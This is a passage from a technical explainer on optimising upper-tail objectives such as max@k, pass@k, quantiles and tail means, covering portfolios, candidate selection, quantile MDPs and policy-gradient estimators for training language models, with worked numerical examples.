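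| Entropic, β = 3 | concave | convex | 0.584 | 0.417 |

Max@k is convex because the best of k draws from a portfolio split between two assets can't exceed the average of each asset's best draw, weighted by the same split. The upper-tail mean is convex for a similar reason, since each asset's average over the portfolio's best outcomes can't exceed its average over its own best outcomes. The entropic objective is convex by Hölder's inequality, which bounds the expected value of a product.

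A weighted average of quantiles is convex in the payoffs exactly when its weights never decrease from the worst outcome to the best. This restates a condition in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026). The upper-tail mean and max@k both meet this condition. Wang and Wu state an equivalence for risk-averse objectives which, with the signs reversed, shows that the same condition makes an objective concave in the probabilities. They also prove that, among objectives that rise by a fixed amount when every reward rises by a fixed amount, only multiples of the mean are concave in both the probabilities and the payoffs. This class includes every objective in the table.

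Maximising an upper-tail objective therefore favours concentration when payoffs add. With no limit on individual holdings, some single asset is always at least as good as any portfolio, so the investor only needs to check each asset in turn. The problem becomes difficult when limits on holdings give the feasible set many more corners, as in the example with 30 assets. Finance applies the same functions to losses and minimises them. *New class of distortion risk measures and their tail asymptotics* (2015) includes the max@k weighting among its coherent risk measures, under which a combined position is never riskier than the sum of its parts. Such a measure is convex, and minimising it rewards diversification.

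A quantile puts all its weight at one position, so it fails the test. It is neither convex nor concave in the payoffs. Splitting the budget between two copies of B lowers the 0.8-quantile from 1 to 0.5, but if each copy won only 19% of the time, the same split would raise it from 0 to 0.5.

This makes quantile portfolios hard to optimise. Xia and Pan cite a 2007 proof by Benati and Rizzi that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. For example, suppose an investor estimates the 0.8-quantile from 100 equally likely scenarios. The quantile is the 80th-lowest payoff, so it reaches a target only if at least 21 of the payoffs do. Once the investor has chosen the 21 scenarios in which the portfolio must reach the target, a linear program can find the best portfolio, but there are about 2 × 10²¹ ways to choose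 those scenarios.

Mixed-integer programs handle this choice by adding a 0-or-1 variable for each scenario, indicating whether the scenario has to reach the target. Solvers can rule out many combinations without examining each one, and the answer is exact. However, Xia and Pan report that current solvers struggle with medium and large problems. Other researchers smooth out small irregularities in the quantile or replace it with a tail mean, but these methods aren't guaranteed to find the best portfolio.

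If returns are jointly normal, the problem is simpler because each quantile is the portfolio's mean plus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. For quantiles below the median, which matter most in finance, the multiple is negative and the objective is concave. Above the median, the multiple is positive, so the objective is convex and maximising it again favours the corners.

### Varying the weights of a neural network

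Training a language model adjusts the network's weights rather than setting each answer's probability directly. The weights affect the probabilities of many answers at once through a nonlinear function. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally average their policies, so an objective that is concave in the probabilities, even the expected reward, may not be concave in the weights.

Gradient ascent can get trapped on the worse side even when a network has only one weight, θ. Suppose the network receives two equally common prompts and solves the first with probability σ(θ − 3) and the second with probability σ(−θ − 3), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Solving the first earns a reward of 1 and solving the second earns 1/2. At θ = 0 the network rarely solves either, and its expected reward is about 0.04. Gradient ascent on expected reward approaches 0.5 if it starts from θ = 1, but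 only 0.25 if it starts from θ = −1. Max@10 also has a trap, a local maximum of about 0.27 near θ = −1.9, although the dip between it and the better side is only about 0.01 deep. Neither trap would exist if the algorithm could set the two success probabilities independently.

Xia and colleagues say that neural-network methods for optimising tail means of total reward are prone to local optima and slow convergence. Xia and Pan also report local optima for gradient methods that optimise quantiles.

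Quantiles have a further problem when rewards are 0 or 1. If a policy succeeds with probability p, its τ-quantile is 0 when p is at most 1 − τ, and 1 when p is higher. Raising the success rate from 1% to 19%, or from 21% to 100%, therefore leaves the 0.8-quantile unchanged. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so it gives no information about how to improve the policy.

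The other upper-tail objectives have a useful gradient, though some lose it as the success rate p rises. The upper-tail mean of a 0-or-1 reward is p/α until p reaches α, and 1 after that. At α = 0.1, its slope is therefore ten times that of the ordinary mean while p is below 10%, and zero above that. Pass@k flattens gradually, with slope k(1−p)^(k−1). For k = 10, the slope is about 9 at a success rate of 1%, but only 0.02 at 50%. The entropic objective at β = 3 still has a slope of about 0.3 when success is nearly certain. These are slopes with respect to p, and training also has to estimate them from samples.

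### Choosing k different candidates

Mixing A and B independently gives max@2 = 0.55, but a system that can coordinate its attempts can try each once and raise the expected best result to 0.625, because the fallback is always available. The general problem is to choose k different candidates out of n to maximise the expected best result. *Hitting the High Notes* (Mehta, Nadav and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agency that can fund only k of n competing vaccine projects, when people will ultimately use the best vaccine.

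Choosing the candidates with the highest average scores can produce a team with a low expected best score. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, ten candidates always score 1.1, and ten others score 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The steady candidates have the higher average, so choosing a team of ten by average selects all of them, and the team's best score is 1.1. A team of the ten risky candidates has an expected best score of about 6.51. Nine risky candidates and one steady one do slightly better, at about 6.55, and adding a second steady candidate to that team would not raise its best score.

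The best choice therefore depends on how candidates complement each other. A rule that scores each candidate separately gives identical candidates the same score, so in this example its scores give no reason to combine nine risky candidates with one steady one. Mehta and colleagues describe earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghu on such rules. Choosing candidates by either their individual max@k (the expected best of k samples from the candidate) or their upper-tail mean (the mean of the candidate's best 1/k of outcomes) guarantees at least a constant fraction of the best possible result. But no rule that scores candidates separately can guarantee more than 8/9 of the best result.

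A simple alternative is a greedy algorithm that, at each step, adds the candidate that most increases the expected best score of the set chosen so far. It has a guarantee because the expected best score is submodular, meaning that a candidate adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. If the best score so far is m, a new candidate with score v adds max(v − m, 0), which never increases as m rises. *Three-Objective Integral R2 Subset Selection* (2026) proves that a maximum is submodular and that integration preserves the property. The same argument covers an expected maximum, even when the candidates' scores are correlated.

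If scores are never negative, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Submodularity ensures that each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the optimum, so after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k < 1/e of the optimum. In the example with 20 candidates, the greedy algorithm finds the best team. It first picks a steady candidate, because a steady candidate's average is slightly higher than a risky one's. Another steady candidate would then add nothing, while a risky one would add 0.89, so it picks risky candidates for the other nine places.

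Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even when the candidates are independent and their distributions are fully known. But for any fixed error ε, earlier researchers found a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches at least 1 − ε of the optimum, and Mehta and colleagues give one that does so in nearly linear time. They merge very high scores into one value, discard very low ones and round the rest, which leaves a fixed number of candidate types. Within a type, a candidate with a higher average is always at least as good, so the only remaining choice is how many to take from each type.

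Ranking candidates by a quantile also works under some conditions. Mehta and colleagues rank each candidate by the score it exceeds with probability 1/√k, which is its 0.9-quantile when k = 100. They prove that taking the top k achieves at least 1/32 of the optimum for a class of distributions that includes the normal, uniform and exponential. They didn't try to improve this constant. In their tests on predicting the popularity of tweets, the rule performed about as well as one of Kleinberg and Raghu's. But the 20-candidate example is outside this class of distributions, and the quantile rule picks the ten steady candidates because a risky candidate's chance of scoring above 0 is too small to affect its quantile.

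A small change to the objective makes the problem much harder. In some auctions the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a seller who can admit only k bidders wants to maximise the expected second-highest value. A bidder may add nothing alone but a lot alongside a particular rival, so the objective is not submodular. Mehta and colleagues prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum.

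## Planning over many steps: why standard methods fail and how hard the problem is

So far, each choice has produced its reward in a single step. In a game or a course of medical treatment, rewards arrive over many steps, and the agent can react to earlier results. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the process is in some state, and the agent picks an action and receives a reward. The process then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. It ends after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and the agent's score is its total reward.

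With 10 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to every state at every step. Backward induction finds the best one without trying them all. It starts at the last step and finds the best action, and its value, for each state. It then moves back one step at a time, picking for each state the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and average value of the next state. Li, Zhong and Brandeau (2017), in *Quantile Markov Decision Processes*, attribute the method's success to the linearity of expectation, which makes the expected total reward equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. Past rewards add the same constant to every option, so they don't change which action is best.

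### When past rewards change the best action

Suppose an agent first receives a random bonus, which is 1/2 with probability 1/5 and otherwise 0. It then reaches the same state either way and chooses between option A (a guaranteed 1/2) and option B (1 with probability 1/4, otherwise 0). There are four deterministic policies.

| Without bonus | With bonus | 0.7-quantile of total | Mean of best 40% of totals |
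|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | B | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| A | B | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| B | A | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under both objectives gambles without the bonus and plays safe with it. Backward induction can't find this policy if it looks only at the current state. If it maximises the 0.7-quantile of the remaining reward, it chooses A with or without the bonus, because A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0. If it maximises the mean of the best 40% instead, it always chooses B, which is worth 0.625 compared with 0.5 for A.

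The remedy is to include the running total of reward in the state. The probability of beating a fixed target is the expected value of a final reward that is 1 if the total exceeds the target and 0 otherwise, so backward induction can maximise it using the enlarged state. Tracking how much more reward the agent needs is equivalent.

Xia and Pan use this to extend their method for long-run rewards to totals over a finite horizon. In the example, if the search starts with A in both cases, its first target is 1/2. Switching to B without the bonus lowers the probability of totalling 1/2 or less from 0.8 to 0.6. This is below 0.7, so the quantile rises to 1, which no policy can beat.

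The entropic objective doesn't need this extra memory. The exponential of the total reward is a product with one factor per step, so past rewards multiply the value of every option by the same positive number and don't change which option is best.

For the other objectives, how much the memory enlarges the problem depends on how many running totals are possible. If every reward is a whole number from 0 to 10 and there are 100 steps, the agent can have at most 1,001 different totals. With arbitrary rewards, the number of totals can double at every step, reaching about 10¹⁵ after 50 steps, so a planner has to round them.

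### Carrying the quantile level as a variable

Li, Zhong and Brandeau keep track of a quantile level instead of the running total. Their dynamic programme computes v(s, q), the highest q-quantile of future reward that any policy can achieve from state s, for every level q at once. The quantile level works like a budget for failure. To reach a target at the τ-quantile, the agent can afford to miss it in slightly less than a share τ of cases, and it can divide those misses unevenly between the possible next states. If an action pays r and leads to state sᵢ with probability pᵢ, its value at level τ is

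max over q₁, …, qₙ of the minimum over i of [r + v(sᵢ, qᵢ)], subject to Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ τ.

The minimum leaves out any state with qᵢ = 1, where the agent has given up on the target. To solve this, the algorithm starts every qᵢ at 0 and repeatedly raises qᵢ for the next state with the lowest value.

In the bonus example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.7. Without the bonus, it can reach a total of 1 only by choosing B, which requires a level just above 0.75. This uses slightly more than 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of the budget. The remainder allows a level of almost 0.5 in the state with the bonus, where A reaches 1 for certain. So the agent raises its target quantile after bad luck and lowers it after good luck. An agent that reset its level to 0.7 in each state would choose A in both, which is the same inconsistency that made the coin-toss money pump possible.

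With whole-number rewards of size at most R, S states, A actions and T steps, the algorithm's running time is proportional to AST times the larger of RT and S. With other rewards, the function v can become exponentially complicated. Li, Zhong and Brandeau suggest rounding the rewards or storing v at a fixed set of levels, such as 10,000.

Dividing the budget requires knowing the transition probabilities. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) gives an equation that avoids this by drawing the next level uniformly at random. The value of an action at level τ is the τ-quantile of the sum of the immediate reward and the best value available at the next state and the random level. In the example, the best payoff at the final choice is 1/2 (from A) at levels up to 0.75 and 1 (from B) above that. Drawing the level at random and adding the bonus gives a total of 1/2 with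 probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.35 and 1.5 with probability 0.05. The 0.7-quantile is again 1. No single policy produces this whole distribution, but the equation is still correct because the agent uses only one level in each state it reaches.

Hau and colleagues turned this equation into a form of Q-learning, which is possible because a learner can estimate quantiles from samples. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of action values and adjusts one entry after each observed transition. Their version adds a dimension to the table for the quantile level and penalises overestimates and underestimates unequally, as quantile regression does. They prove that the table converges if every entry keeps receiving updates and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. It converges to an approximation because the method uses a grid of quantile levels and a smoothed penalty.

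They first tested the equation on seven small problems with known transition probabilities, aiming for the 0.25-quantile. It matched or beat five other methods on every problem. On a walk along the edge of a cliff, it scored −9.11, while a method that reapplies the quantile at every step scored −86.10. They report a similar pattern for quantile levels from 0.05 to 0.95. The Q-learning version's policies performed about as well as the dynamic programme's.

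### Tail means and the order of optimisation

The upper-tail mean is the minimum over y of y + E[max(R − y, 0)]/α. For a fixed y, this formula is an expected final reward, so backward induction with a running total of rewards can maximise it. In their work on distributional dynamic programming, Ávila Pires and colleagues similarly add a record of past rewards to the state, and they compute whole distributions of future reward backwards instead of single values. Their framework covers both lower and upper tails, but the upper tail needs a subtler proof.

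The mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes is the maximum over y of y − E[max(y − R, 0)]/α, so a planner can maximise over y and the policy in either order. The mean of the best fraction α is instead the minimum over y of a similar expression, and the planner needs the policy for which this minimum is highest. Fixing y first and then optimising the policy may not find it.

A single choice between A and B at α = 1/2 shows what can go wrong. For y between 0 and 1/2, the formula gives 1 − y for A and 1/2 + y/2 for B. The larger of the two is lowest at y = 1/3, where both equal 2/3. A and B are then tied, so a planner that fixes y = 1/3 may pick either one. Each is worth only 1/2, while the mixture described earlier is worth 2/3. A proof for the upper tail must show that swapping the maximum and minimum leaves the value unchanged, which follows from concavity in the probabilities. It must then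 find the right mixture of the tied policies.

If the planner instead divides the tail between next states, as the quantile programme divides its budget, the lower tail becomes the difficult case. In the bonus example, the best 40% of totals contains every outcome with the bonus and a quarter of those without it. The upper-tail mean is the highest average over all such divisions, so the planner can maximise over divisions and policies in either order. The lower-tail mean is the lowest average, so the planner has to minimise over divisions while maximising over policies, and the order matters. Hau and colleagues note that earlier work had found an error in a set of lower-tail equations from 2015 that other researchers had already built on.

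### Why evaluating a quantile exactly is PP-hard

Even computing a quantile of a known policy's total reward can be intractable. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026) prove that deciding whether this quantile is at most a given number is PP-hard, even with two states and only one action, so that there is nothing to plan.

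PP is the class of yes-or-no questions about whether more than half of a fast randomised program's possible runs answer yes. Answering one can amount to counting exponentially many cases. PP includes all of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A problem is PP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PP. Most complexity theorists think it is impossible to solve every problem in PP quickly.

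The proof turns a counting problem into a reward distribution. Suppose three items weigh 3, 5 and 6, and at each of three steps a fair coin decides whether the next item's weight is added to the total. All eight subsets of items are equally likely, and five of them weigh 8 or less. The fifth-lowest total is 8 and the sixth-lowest is 9, so the 0.5625-quantile is 8 and the 0.6875-quantile is 9. With n items, the quantile at level (M − 1/2)/2ⁿ is within a weight limit exactly when at least M subsets are within it. Deciding whether at least M subsets are within the limit is PP-hard in general.

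This doesn't rule out good approximations, because the hard cases require extreme precision. With 100 items, changing the subset count by one changes the probability by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Simulating the policy 10,000 times gives every cumulative probability to within 0.014 with 95% confidence, however many states there are. The sample's 0.8-quantile then lies between the true 0.786- and 0.814-quantiles. Those two rewards may be far apart if the distribution has a gap there, so the reward estimate can be imprecise even when the probability estimates are precise. Exact evaluation is also fast when the weights are small whole numbers, because there are few running totals to track.

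### Planning several attempts

Under max@k, an agent that makes its attempts one after another can also use the results of earlier ones. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) study this case in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*. In their opening example, the agent has two attempts and keeps the better result. A safe action gives a reward of 1/2 with probability 1 − γ, where γ is small, and otherwise 0. The risky action is the same as option B.

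If the agent has to fix its plan in advance, it should try each action once. The expected best result is 1/4 + (3/4)(1 − γ)/2, or 5/8 − 3γ/8. An agent that can see its first result should start with the safe action. If that succeeds, it can gamble without risking the 1/2 it already has, for an expected result of 5/8. If the safe action fails, it should try it again, which is worth (1 − γ)/2. The overall value is

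(1 − γ)·5/8 + γ·(1 − γ)/2 = 5/8 − γ/8 − γ²/2.

Poiani and colleagues give this value as 5/8 − γ(1/8 + γ), where the γ² term is twice what it should be. The error doesn't affect their conclusion. With the correct formula, the adaptive plan is better for every γ below 1/2. At γ = 0.1 it achieves 0.6075, compared with 0.5875 for the fixed plan. Two independent attempts with the same random policy achieve at most about 0.530.

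A second construction shows that the loss from ignoring earlier results can be a constant factor, even for large k. The safe action gives a reward of 1/k with probability 1/k, and the risky one gives 1/2 with probability 1/k². An adaptive agent plays safe until its first success, then takes the risky action on every remaining attempt. For large k, its expected best result is about 0.816/k. The best fixed schedule, which can still use a different policy for each attempt, plays safe on about 69% of attempts and gets about 0.653/k. The ratio between the two results approaches 1.249, which Poiani and colleagues round down to 1.24. Other problems might have larger gaps.

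Poiani and colleagues prove that, to act optimally, the agent needs to know only the current state, step and attempt number, the best total from earlier attempts, and the running total of the current one. In their example, each of two attempts starts with a random reward of 0 or 1, after which the agent adds either a certain 1/2 or a risky 1 with probability 1/4. Suppose the second attempt starts with 1. If the first attempt scored 1/2, the agent should play safe and finish with 3/2. If the first attempt scored 3/2, playing safe gains nothing, so the agent should gamble. The best policy has an expected best total of 1.3125, and forgetting either total lowers this to about 1.281.

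Poiani and colleagues compare this with language-model methods that generate solutions in sequence and use earlier attempts to improve later ones. In their model, sampling independently is worse than learning from earlier attempts. But the model includes only the number of attempts, not the time that can be saved by running independent attempts in parallel.

To plan efficiently, they round each reward to a grid of width κ, which lowers the expected result by at most 2κH over a horizon of H steps. For an error of about ε, the running time grows in proportion to kS²AH⁵/ε², which is polynomial in both 1/ε and the size of the problem. The paper omits the factor k when it states this bound, although its formula in terms of κ includes it.

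Near-exact planning is NP-hard, even for two attempts. In the proof, the first attempt has scored L + 1, and the second will add up a random subset of given whole numbers. Before the subset is drawn, the agent must choose a bonus, which is either slightly more than 1 for certain, or 0 or 2 on the toss of a fair coin. The certain bonus has a slightly higher average, so it is better when the subset's sum is above L. If the sum is below L, neither bonus can beat the first attempt. If the sum is exactly L, the certain bonus beats the first attempt only slightly, while the coin toss has a 50% chance of beating it by 1 and loses nothing otherwise. The coin toss is therefore the better choice exactly when some subset adds up to L, and deciding whether one does is a well-known NP-complete problem. This doesn't contradict the approximation result, because the two bonuses differ in value by an exponentially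 small amount.

### Learning about rare payoffs

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent must also learn them from samples. Poiani and colleagues assume a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state. In the worst case, finding a policy within ε of the best takes a number of samples proportional to kSAH³/ε², which is k times as many as expected reward requires. Their algorithm matches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when ε is small and the transition probabilities are the same at every step. If the probabilities vary between steps, the upper bound on the samples it needs is H times larger.

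The factor k comes from problems where each attempt succeeds with probability about 1/k. Suppose k = 100 and two actions succeed 1% and 1.1% of the time. Using the better one raises pass@100 from about 63.4% to 66.9%. Telling the two apart takes on the order of p/Δ² samples, or 10,000 here, where p is the success rate and Δ is the difference between the two rates. An equal gain in expected reward could come from choosing the better of two actions that succeed about half the time and differ by 3.5 percentage points. Telling those apart takes only about 200 samples.

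Quantiles are hard to learn when a policy's success rate is close to the level at which the quantile jumps. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues measure this by ρ, the smallest gap, over all policies, between τ and the probability of scoring below the τ-quantile. If option B won 22% of the time, its gap at τ = 0.8 would be 0.02, and at 21% it would be 0.01. They prove that every learner has a total shortfall over N episodes at least proportional to (H/ρ)√(AN) on some two-state problems, so halving ρ doubles this minimum. Their own algorithm's guarantee is much weaker because it allows an initial loss that grows exponentially with 1/ρ.

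The difficulty of rare rewards is especially clear in bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown reward distributions. In extreme bandits, which Carpentier and Valko studied in 2014, the learner's goal is the highest single reward instead of the highest total. Suppose it has n tries and ten options, nine of which always give 0, while the tenth gives 1 with probability 1/n. Someone who knew the right option would have about a 63% chance of getting a 1 at least once. The learner gets only zeros until its first 1, and by then knowing the best option no longer helps. The best chance it can guarantee is about 9.5%, by dividing its tries equally among the options. If its goal were average reward per try, not knowing the right option would lower its expected result by less than 1/n. Learners can do better when moderately high rewards help predict extreme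 ones, for example when the tails follow a known power law.

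## How models are trained on upper-tail objectives

A language model can give an astronomical number of answers to one prompt, which makes exact planning infeasible, so training relies on samples. In the policy-gradient method, the model answers a prompt several times, and each answer receives a weight based on its reward. A small change to the network's parameters then raises the probability of each answer in proportion to its weight. The update is the average of A·∇log π(y) over the sampled answers y, where A is the weight and ∇log π(y) is the direction in which the log-probability of y rises fastest. Because probabilities add up to one, adding the same constant to every weight changes how noisy the update is but not its average. Most methods therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward and use the difference, called the advantage, as the weight. Answers with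 a negative advantage become less likely. A baseline that depends on the answer's own reward usually makes the update wrong on average.

### The weight each objective gives an answer

An answer's weight is the rate at which the objective rises as probability moves to that answer. For expected reward, the weight is the reward r.

The gradient of pass@k is the gradient of the success probability p multiplied by k(1−p)^(k−1), which falls as p rises. With k = 10, this multiplier is above 1 only at success rates below about 23%. All correct answers to a prompt share the same multiplier, so pass@k training differs from ordinary training only in how much weight it gives each prompt. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, explain the falling multiplier as opportunity cost. If a model already succeeds half the time, all ten attempts fail less than once in a thousand times, so making the same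 answers more likely barely raises pass@10 and takes probability from other answers.

For max@k, the starting point is the integral of 1 − F(t)^k, where F(t) is the probability of scoring t or less. Moving probability from the worst answer to one with reward r lowers F(t) everywhere below r, and 1 − F^k rises at the rate kF^(k−1). The weight is therefore

k ∫ F(t)^(k−1) dt, with the integral running from the lowest reward to r.

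F(t)^(k−1) is the chance that k−1 other attempts all score t or less, so the integral is the average amount by which this answer beats the best of them, counting zero when it doesn't. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues call this the expected improvement in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026). If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight is r^k. At k = 10, an answer scoring 0.95 gets a weight of 0.60 and an answer scoring 0.5 gets 0.001.

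The formula for the upper-tail mean takes a minimum over a threshold y. A small change in y has no first-order effect at the minimum, so an answer's weight is the amount by which its reward exceeds the threshold, divided by α.

Suppose an update slightly lowers the probability of scoring at or below a quantile q. The quantile then rises by the drop in probability divided by f(q), the density of rewards at q. Every answer above q therefore gets the same weight, 1/f(q), however far above q it scores.

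| Objective | Weight on an answer with reward r |
|---|---|
| Expected reward | r |
| pass@k | k(1−p)^(k−1) if correct, otherwise 0 |
| max@k | k times the integral of F^(k−1) up to r |
| Upper-tail mean | max(r − q, 0)/α, where q is the (1−α)-quantile |
| Entropic | exp(βr) / (β·E[exp(βR)]) |
| τ-quantile | 1/f(q) if r > q, otherwise 0 |

The density at q is hard to estimate from a few samples. With 64 samples, a window around q that holds 5% of the probability contains only about three, so the estimate is typically off by more than half. With pass-or-fail rewards, the density doesn't exist. The density only scales the update for a given prompt, so training on a single prompt could ignore it, but when training averages over many prompts, the density determines how much each prompt counts.

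### From symbolic regression to best-of-N

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a dataset, and only the best formula found matters. In *Deep symbolic regression* (2021), Brenden Petersen and colleagues trained a network for this task with what they called a risk-seeking policy gradient. The network generates a batch of formulas, and the method keeps the top fraction and weights each one by how far its reward exceeds a threshold.

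A method that takes its threshold from the batch it trains on doesn't optimise exactly the upper-tail mean. Suppose it keeps the best m of n samples and uses the best discarded sample's reward as the threshold. Each retained sample's weight is then how much the total reward of the top m would fall without that sample. The update therefore follows, on average, the gradient of the expected total reward of the best m of n samples. In small batches, this objective can differ a lot from the upper-tail mean. For example, on a pass-or-fail task with a 5% success rate, the slope of the upper-tail mean with respect to the success rate is 10 at α = 0.1. Keeping the best one of ten samples gives an average slope of 6.3, and keeping the best ten of a hundred gives 9.7.

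When m = 1, the method optimises the expected best of n, which is also the goal of best-of-N-aware fine-tuning for language models. Bagirov and colleagues describe two early versions. Yinlam Chow and colleagues (2024) reward only the best answers in a group, measured against the group's average. Yunhao Tang and colleagues (2025) weight the best answer by its lead over the second best. In both, at most a few answers in each group affect the update, and the objective's k must equal the number of samples.

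A simpler approach weights all k answers in a group by the group's highest reward. A bad answer then gets credit for appearing alongside a good one, which Zhang and colleagues call "hitchhiking". The rule is still correct on average, since a bad answer also appears in groups with nothing good in them. But it is very noisy, and Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way did worse as k rose from 2 to 8.

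Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis reduced the noise in *Pass@k Policy Optimization* (2025), known as PKPO. Their method draws more than k answers and averages over every group of k they could form. With 16 answers and k = 8, there are 12,870 such groups, but simple counting formulas avoid listing them. For pass-or-fail rewards with c correct answers out of n, each correct answer gets the weight

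k · C(n−c, k−1) / C(n−1, k−1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k−1 competitors that contain only wrong answers. RSPO uses the same formula. For graded rewards without ties, its weights are also algebraically identical to PKPO's, although Zhang and colleagues derive them differently.

Estimating p by c/n and substituting it into k(1−p)^(k−1) gives a biased weight, because the answer's own success counts towards the estimate of how often its competitors succeed. If one of 16 answers is correct and k = 8, this method gives the correct answer a weight of 5.1, while the counting formula gives 8. Rare successes on the hardest prompts therefore get too little weight.

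### From five samples to five weights

The estimator that Takashiro and colleagues recommend for max@k works as follows.

1. Sample n answers to the prompt, where n is larger than k, and score them.
2. For each answer i, compute uᵢ, the average highest reward over all groups of k that contain i.
3. Compute vᵢ, the average highest reward over all groups of k that don't contain i.
4. Use k(uᵢ − vᵢ) as the answer's weight.

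If the answers are sorted from worst to best with no ties, answer i is the best in C(i−1, k−1) of the groups that contain it. A better answer at position j is the best in C(j−2, k−2) of those groups. These counts give uᵢ, and repeating the method without answer i gives vᵢ.

Suppose k = 3 and a model writes five programs, which pass 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 of five tests. The reward in the table is the number of tests passed, and the table omits the common factor of k.

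| Tests passed | Expected-reward advantage | PKPO and RSPO | uᵢ | vᵢ | uᵢ − vᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.75 | 0 | 3.83 | 4.50 | −0.67 |
| 1 | −1.50 | 0 | 3.83 | 4.50 | −0.67 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.17 | 3.83 | 4.50 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 4.00 | 4.25 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 2.67 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 2.25 |

The program that passes three tests is better than average, so training on expected reward makes it more likely, but max@3 training makes it less likely. Six groups of three include this program. The best program in the group passes five tests in three of them and three tests in the other three, so the average best score is 4. The four groups without it have an average best score of 4.25, because three of them include the program that passes five tests.

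On hard prompts, most batches provide no training signal. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and answers 16 times per batch, all the answers are wrong in 85% of batches, and with pass-or-fail rewards every weight in those batches is zero. Drawing only k answers loses even more signal, because the counting formula then gives a lone success a weight of k but gives two successes a weight of zero each. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 2k samples and as many more as the budget allows.

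### Variance and the choice of baseline

PKPO and RSPO never give an answer a negative weight. Subtracting a constant from the weights wouldn't change the average update, but it would change the update from any single batch. Positive weights make answers more likely simply because the model produced them, and make the answers it didn't produce less likely.

Researchers disagree about whether the lack of negative weights is harmful. Zhang and colleagues consider it an advantage, because a log-probability has no lower limit and pushing it down can destabilise training. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) blame it for PKPO's poor results in their tests, in which the model's answers quickly lost variety. Neither group isolated the effect, which would require adding a baseline and changing nothing else.

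The obvious baseline, the average PKPO weight of the other answers in the batch, is biased because each answer's reward is used to compute the others' weights and so affects its own baseline. When Takashiro and colleagues simulated a simple bandit problem, the error from this baseline stayed about the same as the number of batches grew from a thousand to a million, while the errors of PKPO and of their own method kept shrinking.

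A leave-two-out baseline can reduce variance in PKPO. The baseline for answer i is the average of the other answers' weights, each recomputed with i removed from the competitors. Subtracting this baseline from answer i's PKPO weight gives exactly uᵢ − vᵢ. These differences add up to zero in every batch, and computing them all takes time proportional to n². The method needs at least k+1 samples. In the bandit simulations, it reduced variance most at moderate values of k, because a large k leaves too few distinct sets of competitors for a reliable baseline.

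Takashiro and colleagues also trained a small Llama model at k = 2, with three random seeds. By the end of training, their estimate of gradient variance was 77.4% lower than with PKPO. They estimated the variance from the running averages of gradients and squared gradients kept by Adam, a standard training algorithm, because measuring it directly would have taken a lot of compute. The figure is therefore smoothed over recent updates, during which the model was changing. It supports the claim that the baseline reduces noise, but it doesn't establish how large the reduction is at other values of k or in larger models.

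Some methods with different derivations are almost the same. Subtracting the batch average of u from each uᵢ gives (n−k)/n times uᵢ − vᵢ, so here a baseline that includes the answer's own reward changes only the size of the step. In tests on five coding benchmarks, Bagirov and colleagues found that a version that subtracts the batch mean and divides by the standard deviation did better than PKPO's weights. GRPO, a widely used training method, standardises the rewards within each group of answers in the same way.

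With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation removes almost all the effect of k. After the max@k calculation, all correct answers to a prompt share one value and all wrong answers share another. Standardising these values gives the same result as standardising the original rewards of 1 and 0, so the multiplier k(1−p)^(k−1) disappears. The only remaining difference from GRPO is that training stops on any prompt with fewer than k wrong answers, because all its values are then equal. Bagirov and colleagues avoid this problem because their reward is the fraction of tests passed.

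Pass@k estimators that average over groups and use a centred advantage, such as uᵢ − vᵢ, also give no signal when fewer than k answers are wrong, even without the division. Jiang and colleagues criticise this cutoff, but the exact multiplier is already small there, at about 0.03 for k = 4 and a success rate of 80%. The signal is missing mostly because the pass@k objective itself increases little when reliable answers become more reliable.

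### Reusing a batch of answers

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so training systems often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. When the objective is expected reward, the system corrects for this by multiplying each answer's weight by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Max@k depends on whole groups of answers, so the system must instead weight each group by the product of the ratios for all k answers in it.

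Bagirov and colleagues call the exact calculation exponentially hard and approximate it. They write each ratio as 1 + δ and replace the product with one plus the sum of the δs. If eight answers each become 10% more likely, the true product is 2.14 and the approximation gives 1.8. The approximation is good only while the policy has moved very little, and the researchers make just three updates per batch. However, the exact sum can be computed in polynomial time. Once the answers are sorted by reward, the calculation needs sums of products over all subsets of a given size, which a standard recursion provides.

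### Entropic weights and the choice of β

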